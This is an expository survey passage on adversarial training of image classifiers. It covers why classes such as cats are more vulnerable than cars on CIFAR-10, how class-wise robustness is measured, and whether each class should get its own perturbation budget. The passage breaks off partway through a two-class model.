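# Why some classes are easier to attack than others, and whether adversarial training should give each class its own perturbation budget

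## Adversarial training and its unequal results across classes

Adversarial training is a way to make an image classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "ship". Engineers train it on labelled images, adjusting its internal weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. After ordinary training, a network may classify nearly every new photograph correctly and still fail on an adversarial example, an image that somebody has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to fool the network. In adversarial training, engineers produce adversarial examples against the network while it is still learning and train it on those.

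Adversarial training raises a network's average resistance to attack, but it protects some classes far better than others. The engineer must also choose how large a perturbation to train against, and this size can differ between classes.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard formulation. An attacker takes an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and looks for a second image, very close to $x$, that the model assigns to a different class. Ideally, people would not be able to see the difference, but that is hard to turn into a rule a computer can apply, so researchers cap the size of the change at a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$.

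Most work on class differences caps the change to each pixel value separately. If $\delta$ is the change to the whole image, the rule is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in absolute value. The usual budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Some papers instead cap the Euclidean length of $\delta$ (the $\ell_2$ norm), and those budgets cannot be compared directly with per-pixel ones.

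Within the budget, the attacker wants the change that raises the model's loss the most. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts from a small random change and improves it in repeated steps. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write one step in two lines, which in the notation used here are

$$\tilde{\delta} = \delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{(t)}, y)\right)$$

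$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \max\left(\min(\tilde{\delta}, \epsilon), -\epsilon\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The gradient in the first line gives the direction in which changing each pixel value increases the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every value by the same small amount $\alpha$. The second line is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

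*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses $\epsilon = 0.031$ (roughly 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1), a step size of $\alpha = 0.007$ and ten steps for training. If the attack has already brightened a pixel by 0.028 and the gradient still points upward, the next step takes the change to 0.035, and the projection cuts it back to 0.031.

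PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Later attack suites have found failures that plain PGD misses, so a robustness figure means little unless the attack is named. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a network trained against PGD on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, classified 52.88% of test images correctly under PGD but only 35.20% under A3 (adaptive auto attack), a stronger suite. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used for most of the results on classes, accuracy fell from 56.44% to 51.80%.

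### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues express adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the average loss over the data low even under the worst-case attack. In practice the two alternate. For each small batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original, correct labels. Because every image is attacked on every pass, adversarial training usually takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues.

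Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when every image is under attack. Clean error and robust error are the corresponding shares it gets wrong. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network of a common large design reached 95.29% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% clean accuracy, and 47.04% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

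The decision boundary explains how a model can be right about an image and still be open to attack on it. It is the surface in the space of all possible images where the model's prediction changes from one class to another. An image on the correct side of the boundary, but within $\epsilon$ of it, counts as a success in clean accuracy and a failure in robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues accordingly split robust error into two parts that do not overlap:

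$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = R_{\mathrm{nat}} + R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

The clean error, $R_{\mathrm{nat}}$, covers images the model misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error, $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$, covers correctly classified images that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across.

A classifier with lower clean error can have higher robust error, as Zhang and colleagues show with a toy example. A line is divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly makes no clean errors, but every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its output, so its robust error is also 50%.

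Their training method, TRADES, puts this trade-off into the loss:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E} \left\{ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x+\delta)) \right\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for $x$. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any disagreement between the prediction for the clean image and the prediction for the attacked one, whatever the true label, and so pushes the boundary away from the data. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a smaller network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

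Long training harms adversarially trained networks, though it rarely harms ordinary ones. When Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, its robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. It can also distort comparisons between methods. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, matched the 43.4% robust error that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Researchers still guard against the problem by reporting results for both the best and the last saved version of a model, as *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) does.

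### Cats and cars

All the accuracies so far are averages over classes. In 2020 several groups began to examine classes individually. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) presents a toy problem with three classes that the model classifies about equally well, though one lies much nearer the decision boundary than the other two. Clean accuracy does not reveal this difference. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, measured real networks class by class and found cats much more vulnerable than the other CIFAR-10 classes.

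The best-known figures come from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*. They trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 twice, once in the ordinary way and once against PGD, and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, so a shortage of data in some classes cannot explain the differences between them. The table shows the results for the two classes with the highest clean error in ordinary training and the two with the lowest. The last column gives the boundary error, which is robust error minus clean error.

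| Class | Clean error, ordinary training (%) | Clean error, adversarial training (%) | Robust error, adversarial training (%) | Boundary error, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 | 47.9 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 | 39.5 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 | 34.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 | 28.2 |

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every image, so every class had a robust error of 100%. Adversarial training reduced robust error to 34.3% for cars but only to 82.7% for cats. It also raised clean error more for cats, by 23.5 percentage points compared with 4.3 for cars.

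Robust error is 48.4 points higher for cats than for cars. More than half of that gap, 28.7 points, is a difference in clean error, the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. A remedy that only moved the boundary further from the cats the network already recognises would not reduce this part of the gap.

Researchers disagree about how much of the difference between classes comes from adversarial training. Xu and colleagues describe the class differences in ordinary training as negligible, whereas Benz and colleagues say that they already exist and that adversarial training tends to widen them. The figures in the table fit the second description better. After ordinary training, the clean error for cats was about six times that for cars. Adversarial training slightly lowered this ratio, but the gap tripled from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. Xu and colleagues ask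 whether the wider gap is only a result of lower average accuracy, and they use a simplified two-class model to argue that it is not. The gap in percentage points matters most to anyone relying on the classifier, because it reflects the extra cats the classifier gets wrong.

Other networks show a similar spread. *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, reports that an adversarially trained ResNet56 has a robust accuracy of 16.3% on its worst class and 65.8% on its best, with an average of 47.8%. The gap has persisted through several years of better training methods. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, from November 2026, a PGD-trained network has 67.62% robust accuracy under the A3 attack on airplanes, cars, horses, ships and trucks, and 35.98% on birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs.

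Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compared 17 publicly available robust CIFAR-10 models in *GF-Score*. They used the confidence of each prediction, rather than attacks, to calculate a lower bound on the $\ell_2$ change needed to overturn it. Cats had the lowest average score in 13 of the models and dogs in the other four. Shah and colleagues also found that models with higher overall scores tend to have a wider absolute gap between their best and worst classes. But the five highest-scoring models are the five most equal on the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, so the choice between points and ratios matters here too.

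Robust fairness is how evenly a model's robust accuracy is spread across classes. Researchers most often report worst-class robust accuracy, which is the lowest robust accuracy of any class. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters in practice with the example of a traffic system, which might have high average robust accuracy because it is very robust on inanimate objects but still be weak on people.

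### The defender's budget and the attacker's

Research on adversarial training uses two budgets, often both written $\epsilon$. The training budget limits the attack that produces the training examples, and it is the only one the defender chooses. The test budget limits the attack that researchers use to evaluate the finished model, and it represents what a real attacker might do.

Suppose an engineer trains a model against changes of up to 4/255 on images of cats and up to 8/255 on every other class. An attacker who can change pixels by 8/255 will still do so to a picture of a cat, and may well prefer cats, since attackers can concentrate on the weakest class, as Benz and colleagues warned in 2020. Lowering the test budget for cats to 4/255 as well would make the model look fairer without making it more robust on cats. The smaller training budget is justified only if it improves the model's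 results at 8/255. A larger training budget should be judged the same way. Xu and colleagues raised the training budget of some classes to as much as 16/255 but still tested every class at 8/255.

Here, a vulnerable class is one whose images are easily turned into adversarial examples, like cats in CIFAR-10, and a resistant class is one whose images are difficult to turn, like cars. Many papers, including that of Xu and colleagues, call vulnerable classes "hard" and resistant ones "easy". They mean hard or easy to classify, so their "hard" classes are easy to attack. Some papers also call individual images "hard", and a resistant class can contain hard images.

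Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every class, including cats and cars. If each class had its own budget, one could argue for giving cats a smaller one, because the network already struggles to learn them, or a larger one, because they need the most protection.

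## Measuring how hard each class is to attack, and finding out why

An engineer needs to measure how hard each class is to attack before giving each one its own budget. Researchers use several measures, and two classes with similar scores on one can have quite different scores on another. Explaining the scores is harder than measuring them, because vulnerable classes tend to resemble other classes in the dataset and networks also make more mistakes on them without any attack, so there is some evidence for almost every explanation.

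### Survivors, steps and distances

The simplest measure is a class's robust accuracy, the share of its examples that the network still classifies correctly when attacked at a fixed budget such as 8/255. Another is the number of steps the attack needs. In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) attacked a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 with up to 1,000 steps of 0.4/255 each, keeping the total change within 8/255. For each class, they averaged the number of steps before the network's first mistake. Classes that needed more steps also had higher robust accuracy.

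The two measures are linked, and Sun and colleagues note that the step count "integrates" the share of survivors over the steps. To see why, suppose the attack runs for $K$ steps, and let $T$ be the step at which the network first gets an image wrong. Set $T = 0$ if the network is wrong before the attack starts, and $T = K$ if it is still right at the end. An image adds one to its count for each step that begins with the network still right:

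$$T = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \mathbf{1}[T > t]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all the images in class $c$ gives

$$\bar{T}_c = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} S_c(t)$$

where $S_c(t)$ is the share of the class on which the network has made no mistake up to and including step $t$. The mean step count therefore adds up the whole survival curve, while robust accuracy is only the curve's last point, $S_c(K)$ (as long as no image recovers after a first mistake).

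The table gives the number of images the network still gets right under a five-step attack, for two made-up classes of 100 images each.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 100 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Class B | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

Both classes have a robust accuracy of 40%. The mean step count is (100 + 50 + 40 + 40 + 40)/100 = 2.7 for class A and 4.3 for class B. An attacker limited to two steps would succeed on 60% of class A and 10% of class B, a difference that robust accuracy after five steps does not show.

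However, a step count is only a rough guide to distance. At 0.4/255 per step, an attack can reach the edge of an 8/255 budget in 20 steps. An image that fails at step 10 has changed by at most 4/255, but one that fails at step 300 may be no farther from the decision boundary than one that fails at step 20, because the attack may just have taken longer to find a way across. With a limit of 1,000 steps, survivors also dominate the average. Suppose half of a class survives, with each survivor counted as 1,000 steps, and the other half fails within the first 20. The mean then lies between 500 and 510, however quickly those images failed. Average step counts therefore match robust accuracy partly because both depend on how many images survive.

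The most direct measure is the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, which is the image's distance to the decision boundary. *Fairness Through Robustness* plots, for each class, the share of images that the network gets right and that lie farther than $\tau$ from the boundary:

$$\hat{I}_c(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of correctly classified images of class } c \text{ with } d(x) > \tau}{\text{number of images of class } c}$$

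At $\tau = 0$ this is the clean accuracy of the class. The area under the curve is the average distance to the boundary, counting misclassified images as zero, just as the area under the survival curve was the mean step count. Comparing this area with the area for all other images shows whether the class is easier or harder to attack.

Computing the exact distance from an image to a deep network's decision boundary is infeasible, so researchers use bounds. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the boundary cannot be farther away than the altered image that crossed it. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound by averaging the network's output over many noisy copies of an image and calculating a radius within which the averaged prediction will, with high probability, stay the same.

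*Fairness Through Robustness* checks these estimates on logistic regression, a model simple enough for exact distances to be computed. It uses 151 groups of images, some of which are classes and others groups defined by gender or race in two face datasets. Estimates from attacks correctly showed whether a group was closer to the boundary than the rest or farther away in 125 cases, and estimates from smoothing did so in 101. On deep networks, the two kinds of estimate agreed about three-quarters of the time for CIFAR-10 but only 54% of the time for CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 classes, which is little better than chance. Smoothing changes the network before measuring it, so the disagreement does not show which estimate is wrong, but a ranking of 100 classes by either method deserves caution.

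### Budgets too large to separate the classes

Robust accuracy at a fixed budget can't show which classes are easier to attack once every class fails. In *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, Ahn reports that an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-100 has a clean accuracy of 91% on its best class and 39% on its worst. Under attack at 8/255, both figures are 0%. The classes may still lie at very different distances from the decision boundary, and measuring the smallest successful perturbation can reveal this because it doesn't depend on a fixed budget. Counting the steps an attack needs to succeed would help only if each step were smaller than those distances.

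Adversarially trained networks can have the same problem when their robust accuracy is close to zero. Of the eight adversarial training methods that Ahn compared on CIFAR-100, seven had a robust accuracy of 0% on the worst class, and the eighth had 1%. Each class has 100 test images, so the eighth method's lead was one image.

Low clean accuracy causes a different problem by making attack success rates hard to interpret. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which tests networks that label what has changed between two images of the same place, warns against reading these rates by themselves. A high rate means little for a class with few examples or poor clean results. A low rate does not establish robustness either, because an attack has few correct predictions to change when the network rarely recognises the class.

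Plotting each class's accuracy over a range of budgets avoids having to pick one. In *TRIX*, Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025) attacked a TRADES-trained network on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0 to 16/255. As the budget grew, accuracy fell slowly on cars and trucks but quickly on cats, birds and deer. Each curve starts at the class's clean accuracy, so the plot also shows how much of the gap between classes at 8/255 exists before any attack.

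The ranking of classes by robustness can also depend on the attack. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD and a simpler one-step attack. The network correctly classified 54.2% of deer and 49.4% of dogs under the one-step attack, but 36.7% of deer and 38.6% of dogs under PGD.

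### The same extremes under different attacks

The two ends of the ranking are much more stable. Tian and colleagues trained four kinds of robust network on CIFAR-10 and attacked each in five ways, including two that do not need access to the network's weights. In all 20 combinations, cars were the most robust class and cats the least, with a gap of 19 to 51 percentage points. Cars also ranked first in 10 of 17 models by the certified scores of Shah and colleagues, which do not rely on attacks. Among 12 randomly chosen classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Tian and colleagues found a gap of up to 80 points. Even on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where overall robust accuracy was above 95%, the gap was 6 points.

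Stronger attacks usually widen these gaps. When Tian and colleagues replaced the one-step attack with PGD, a standard adversarially trained network lost 16.2 points of accuracy on cats and 9.6 on cars. They then modified PGD to rescale the network's outputs. Near a decision boundary, the network is often almost equally confident in several classes, which can leave PGD without a useful direction to follow. Rescaling exaggerates the small differences and makes the direction clearer. On one of the four networks, this lowered accuracy on deer from 47.9% to 23.0% but accuracy on cars only from 79.3% to 71.8%, so plain PGD had greatly understated the gap between the two classes.

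Tian and colleagues conclude that the dataset itself plays an important part in the ranking. This seems right, since the classes at the extremes stayed the same when they varied the attack and the defence. But all 20 combinations used the same ten classes, so the models always had to distinguish cats from dogs, deer and frogs. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the difficulty comes from cats themselves or from the other classes.

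Some of the ordering appears early in training. *Fairness Through Robustness* tracks 151 groups of images across five ordinarily trained network designs, for a total of 755 comparisons. In more than 80% of them, the first pass through the training data already determined whether the group would end up nearer to the boundary or farther from it than the rest. However, these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. A network trained from scratch on one of the face datasets showed almost no differences between groups after its first pass.

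In the same experiments, both the data and the model seemed to affect how hard a class was to attack. When the networks classified photographs of faces by age group, faces aged 0 to 15 were harder to attack than average in every network design, and faces aged 40 to 60 were easier. For ages 15 to 25 and over 60, the result depended on the design.

### Closeness to other classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, argue that a class is vulnerable mainly because other classes lie close to it. They begin with a mathematical model of two classes in $d$ dimensions:

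$$x \sim \begin{cases} \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I) & \text{for class } +1 \\ \mathcal{N}(-\alpha\mu, I) & \text{for class } -1 \end{cases} \qquad \mu = (\eta, \ldots, \eta)$$

Each class is a cloud of points around a centre. Class +1 is harder because its points are more spread out ($\sigma > 1$). Raising $\alpha$ moves the centre of the other class farther away. A linear classifier places a flat boundary between the clouds where the total error is lowest.

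All $d$ coordinates are equally informative, so the best classifier weights them equally and only has to choose where to put the boundary. In each coordinate, half the distance between the centres is $m = (1+\alpha)\eta/2$. The strongest attack with budget $\epsilon$ shifts every coordinate by $\epsilon$ towards the other class, which has the same effect as reducing $m$ to $g = m - \epsilon$. In this model, then, attacking the data is equivalent to bringing the two classes closer together. The error on the harder class is

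$$R(+1) = \Phi\left(-Ag + \sqrt{\frac{A^2 g^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{2\ln\sigma}{\sigma^2 - 1}}\right), \qquad A = \frac{2\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}{\sigma^2 - 1}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Setting $g = m$ gives the clean error. Theorem 1 of Lee and colleagues states that both the clean and the robust error of the harder class fall as the classes move apart. Theorem 2 states that the difference between the two classes' errors also shrinks. A corollary adds that, for well-separated data in many dimensions, an attack widens the difference more when the classes are close.

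The table works this out for one dimension, with $\sigma = 2$ and a budget of $\epsilon = 1$.

| Half-distance between centres | Clean error, harder class (%) | Clean error, easier class (%) | Robust error, harder class (%) | Robust error, easier class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 35.2 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 12.1 | 4.8 |

The attack widens the gap from about 7 points to 24 for the close pair, and from under 2 points to about 7 for the distant pair. The distant pair's robust errors equal the close pair's clean errors because the attack cancels exactly the extra distance.

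The theorems prove less than the general claim about closeness. The distance between two classes is the same for both, so if the two clouds had the same spread, both classes would have the same error at any distance. In this model, closeness magnifies a difference in error caused by spread, the factor that Xu and colleagues had emphasised in their own two-class model. Closeness could explain why cats do worse than cars only in a model with more than two classes, where some classes can have more near neighbours than others.

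Lee and colleagues tested this on real images by training two networks with TRADES, one on cats and four other animals (horses, deer, dogs and birds) and the other on cats and four vehicles (airplanes, ships, trucks and cars). Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the animal network and the highest in the vehicle network. The cat images were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference alone.

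They also paired birds with deer, horses and trucks, from the nearest class to the most distant. As the distance grew, accuracy on birds rose and the accuracy gap between the two classes shrank, both with and without attacks. When the network had to tell deer, horses and trucks apart, it did about equally well on all three, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because one of them was easier to classify.

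Their evidence on spread is weaker. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Lee and colleagues compared robust accuracy with the average distance to the other classes and with the spread inside the class. Accuracy followed distance closely but showed no apparent relation to spread. They took both measurements from the network's penultimate layer, where each image is a list of learned features. For class $c$ with $N_c$ images and features $g(x)$,

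$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_i g(x_{i,c}), \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_i \left\|g(x_{i,c}) - \mu_c\right\|^2$$

The distance between two classes is the length of the line between their centres, $\|\mu_{c_1} - \mu_{c_2}\|$.

A network that fails to separate cats from dogs will also tend to give them similar features, so a short distance between the two classes may be a result of the failure as much as its cause. The spread of a class's features is also a poor guide to how varied the original photographs are, because training may or may not compress a varied class into similar features. With only ten classes, a few unusual ones can also create or hide a correlation. The regrouping experiment avoids these problems by changing the neighbours directly.

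Medi and colleagues attribute the rapid fall in accuracy on cats, birds and deer to high variability within those classes. Their curves are equally compatible with those classes lying close to other classes, because a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget shows how fast a class fails but not why.

### Taking classes away

Removing classes from the dataset is another way to change which other classes a given class is trained alongside. Sun and colleagues trained three networks against PGD: one on all of CIFAR-10, one without the four classes on which such networks do badly, and one without four on which they do well.

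| Training classes | Average robust error (%) | Worst-class robust error (%) | Worst-class clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 52.90 | 81.20 | 31.47 |
| Without birds, cats, deer and dogs | 35.67 | 49.28 | 6.43 |
| Without cars, frogs, ships and trucks | 57.92 | 80.52 | 32.64 |

Much of the fall from 81.20% to 49.28% is automatic, because removing the worst classes from a list improves the worst result on the list even if nothing happens to the others. In the figures that Tian and colleagues give for a comparable network, crossing out birds, cats, deer and dogs without any retraining leaves a worst robust error of 42.6%. The two networks differ in size and overall accuracy, so the numbers do not match exactly, but retraining need not explain much of the fall.

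Removing the resistant classes is more informative. The worst-class error barely changed, even though each remaining class had to be distinguished from five other classes instead of nine. If the number of other classes alone made a class vulnerable, the error should have fallen. The result fits the idea that the most similar classes matter most, since cats still had to be distinguished from dogs, deer, birds and horses. It fits equally well with cats being vulnerable whatever the other classes are, and only the regrouping with vehicles is evidence against that explanation.

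Tian and colleagues avoided the automatic effect by following individual images. In one adversarially trained network, an attack caused 200 cat images to be classified as dogs. After the researchers removed all dogs from the training set and trained again, 119 of the 200 images withstood the attack, so dogs had been the only real obstacle for most of them. The researchers had thought the images would probably fall into another wrong class, because an image near one boundary would likely be near others too. Some of the 119 might have recovered in any retrained network, though, since the researchers picked images that had failed the first time. Counting recoveries after removing an unrelated class, such as trucks, would show how many.

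In another experiment, Tian and colleagues kept every class but reduced the weight of the robustness term in the TRADES loss from 6 to 0.5 for dogs alone. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs. The training of cats had not changed, so their gain came from the change in how the network was trained on dogs.

### Where attacked images end up

An ordinary PGD attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, but the mistakes are spread very unevenly across those classes. The table shows how a TRADES-trained network classified the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set, according to Tian and colleagues. For the last column, they replaced the background of every image with plain white before the attack.

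| Predicted class | No attack | Attack | Attack, white background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 | 403 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 | 136 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 | 116 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 | 80 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 | 72 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 | 38 |
| Airplane | 18 | 34 | 76 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 | 50 |
| Car | 4 | 16 | 22 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 | 7 |

Five of the nine possible wrong answers are animals, but they account for 87% of the mistakes under attack and 86% without one. The attack more than doubles the number of mistakes, but mostly between classes the network already confused. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that another adversarially trained network also tends to confuse similar classes, and suggests that uneven distances between classes may cause the differences in robustness.

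Sun and colleagues treat this pull towards certain classes as a separate source of unfairness. They found that the classes that attract the most adversarial examples tend to have the lowest robust accuracy. However, Tian and colleagues found that confusion was roughly mutual on all six datasets they examined. If attacks cause many cats to be classified as dogs, they also cause many dogs to be classified as cats. A class that loses many images to other classes must therefore also receive many from them. The correlation could simply reflect this symmetry, so it does not show that the pull makes a class vulnerable.

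Resistant classes are also confused with one another. Attacks often make models mistake cars for trucks and airplanes for ships, yet cars are the most robust class in CIFAR-10. Having one similar class is evidently not enough to make a class vulnerable. Animals are also at a disadvantage because there are more of them to confuse with one another, with six animal classes in CIFAR-10 and four vehicle classes.

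Classes can resemble each other in their backgrounds as well as in their objects. Tian and colleagues showed this by adding coloured backgrounds to MNIST digits, with some digit classes sharing a background. Under attack, the adversarially trained network confused digits with matching backgrounds, although the digits' shapes had not changed. Without an attack, the backgrounds influenced its mistakes far less. Because the researchers chose the backgrounds themselves, this is good evidence that a background can cause confusion between classes.

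The evidence from real photographs is less clear. The cat images that best resisted attack had plain white backgrounds, so Tian and colleagues whitened the backgrounds of the other cat images. This raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The number of cats misclassified as dogs fell by almost half, but the number misclassified as airplanes more than doubled. Some of the improvement might arise because pure white is the maximum pixel value, so an attack that must produce a valid image can only darken the background. The method is not a defence, because the researchers whitened only images that they knew to be cats.

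Sun and colleagues show similar cases among birds. In one, a PGD-trained network classified a bird with spread wings against a blue sky as an airplane. They chose these images as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often backgrounds mislead the network.

### The class or its company

Ahn argues that some classes are intrinsically difficult. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training progressed smoothly for chairs but fluctuated for foxes, and robust accuracy on foxes stayed below 5% at every training budget from 1/255 to 16/255. Difficulty in ordinary training therefore seems to predict vulnerability to attack, but this does not show that foxes are intrinsically difficult. If other classes contain animals that resemble foxes, the model will have trouble telling them apart in ordinary training too.

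The larger groups in CIFAR-100 offer a better argument that a class's difficulty depends on more than having related classes in the dataset. The dataset sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five related classes. Ahn averaged robust accuracy over several training methods and found that seven groups, including small mammals, reptiles and people, scored below 13%, while the other 13 scored above 19%. The flower group and the fruit and vegetable group were near the top. The number of related classes cannot explain this gap, because every class has four. The classes may look more alike in some groups than in others, as two small brown mammals differ less in colour than an orange and a pear do, or the animals may vary more in pose and setting. The group averages cannot separate these possibilities.

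The regrouping experiment gives a firmer answer for cats. Changing only the other classes in the group moved cats from the least robust of five classes to the most robust. Spread could still matter, because closeness does harm in the two-class model by magnifying the effect of a difference in spread, and both could contribute in real data. The experiment also doesn't show that cars would remain resistant in a dataset full of vans, buses and taxis.

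A difficulty score for cats in CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the other classes, such as dogs, deer, frogs, birds and horses, and an engineer who adds or removes a class needs to measure again. The ranking may also change with the network. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* tested aerial and satellite imagery and found no single order of vulnerability that held across datasets and models.

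## What one shared budget does to each class during training

When every class has the same budget, adversarial training produces some examples that cross the decision boundary and others that stay short of it. In tests on Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network after training, an attack at 8/255 pushed most cat images across the boundary but left most car images on the correct side. Early in training, almost every attack succeeds, and the difference between classes grows as the network learns to resist.

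### Past the boundary or short of it

PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, even after the network misclassifies the image, so an image that starts near the decision boundary can finish well beyond it.

Suppose images were points on a line, with a cat at 0, a dog at 3 and a car at 20, and the training budget were 2. The attack moves the cat to 2 and the dog to 1. The network must learn to label the point at 2 a cat and the point at 1 a dog, but no single boundary between the two animals can do both. The attack moves the car only to 18, and the boundary between dogs and cars could lie anywhere from 5 to 18 without causing an error, so the attacked car has little influence on where that boundary goes. A real network can bend its boundary in many dimensions, so the requirements for cats and dogs need not contradict each other, but they are harder to meet than the requirement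 for cars.

The vulnerable class does not lack influence on the weights. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, show this for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If $f^i$ is the network's score for class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{CE}} = r\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{SLM}}, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_{i \neq y} e^{f^i}}{\sum_i e^{f^i}}$$

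where $L_{\mathrm{SLM}}$ compares the correct class's score with the scores of all the others. The factor $r$ is the total probability that the network gives to wrong classes. For an attacked car that the network still recognises with 95% confidence, $r$ is 0.05. For an attacked cat to which it gives only a 10% chance of being a cat, $r$ is 0.9, so the cat counts 18 times as much, other things being equal. Much of each update goes into the examples that are hardest to fit.

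Whether training on an attacked image makes the original image safer depends on where the attack ended. Ding and colleagues call an image's distance to the decision boundary its margin, and prove that lowering the loss exactly at the nearest boundary point, with a suitable step size, increases the margin. Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss at a fixed distance $\epsilon$. This amounts to raising a lower bound on the margin when $\epsilon$ is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound when $\epsilon$ is larger, in which case the margin need not grow. For example, a network can become less confident in its wrong answer on a heavily altered cat image while the nearest successful attack on that image gets no farther away.

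Sun and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole classes. They argue that a fixed budget produces too many adversarial examples for classes that are easy to attack and too few for those that are hard to attack. They also argue that networks have difficulty fitting excessive perturbations.

The excess may still be useful, because the network has to classify those heavily altered cats correctly to withstand attacks on cats that use the same budget. The argument shows how strong training attacks on vulnerable classes can do harm, but it cannot show whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

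### Two classes of unequal spread

Xu and colleagues worked out the effect of a shared budget in a two-class model much like that of Lee and colleagues. The classes are equally common, and their centres are equally far from the origin:

$$x \sim \begin{cases} \mathcal{N}(\theta, K^2\sigma^2 I) & \text{for class } +1 \\ \mathcal{N}(-\theta, \sigma^2 I) & \text{for class } -1 \end{cases} \qquad \theta = (\eta, \ldots, \eta), \quad K > 1$$

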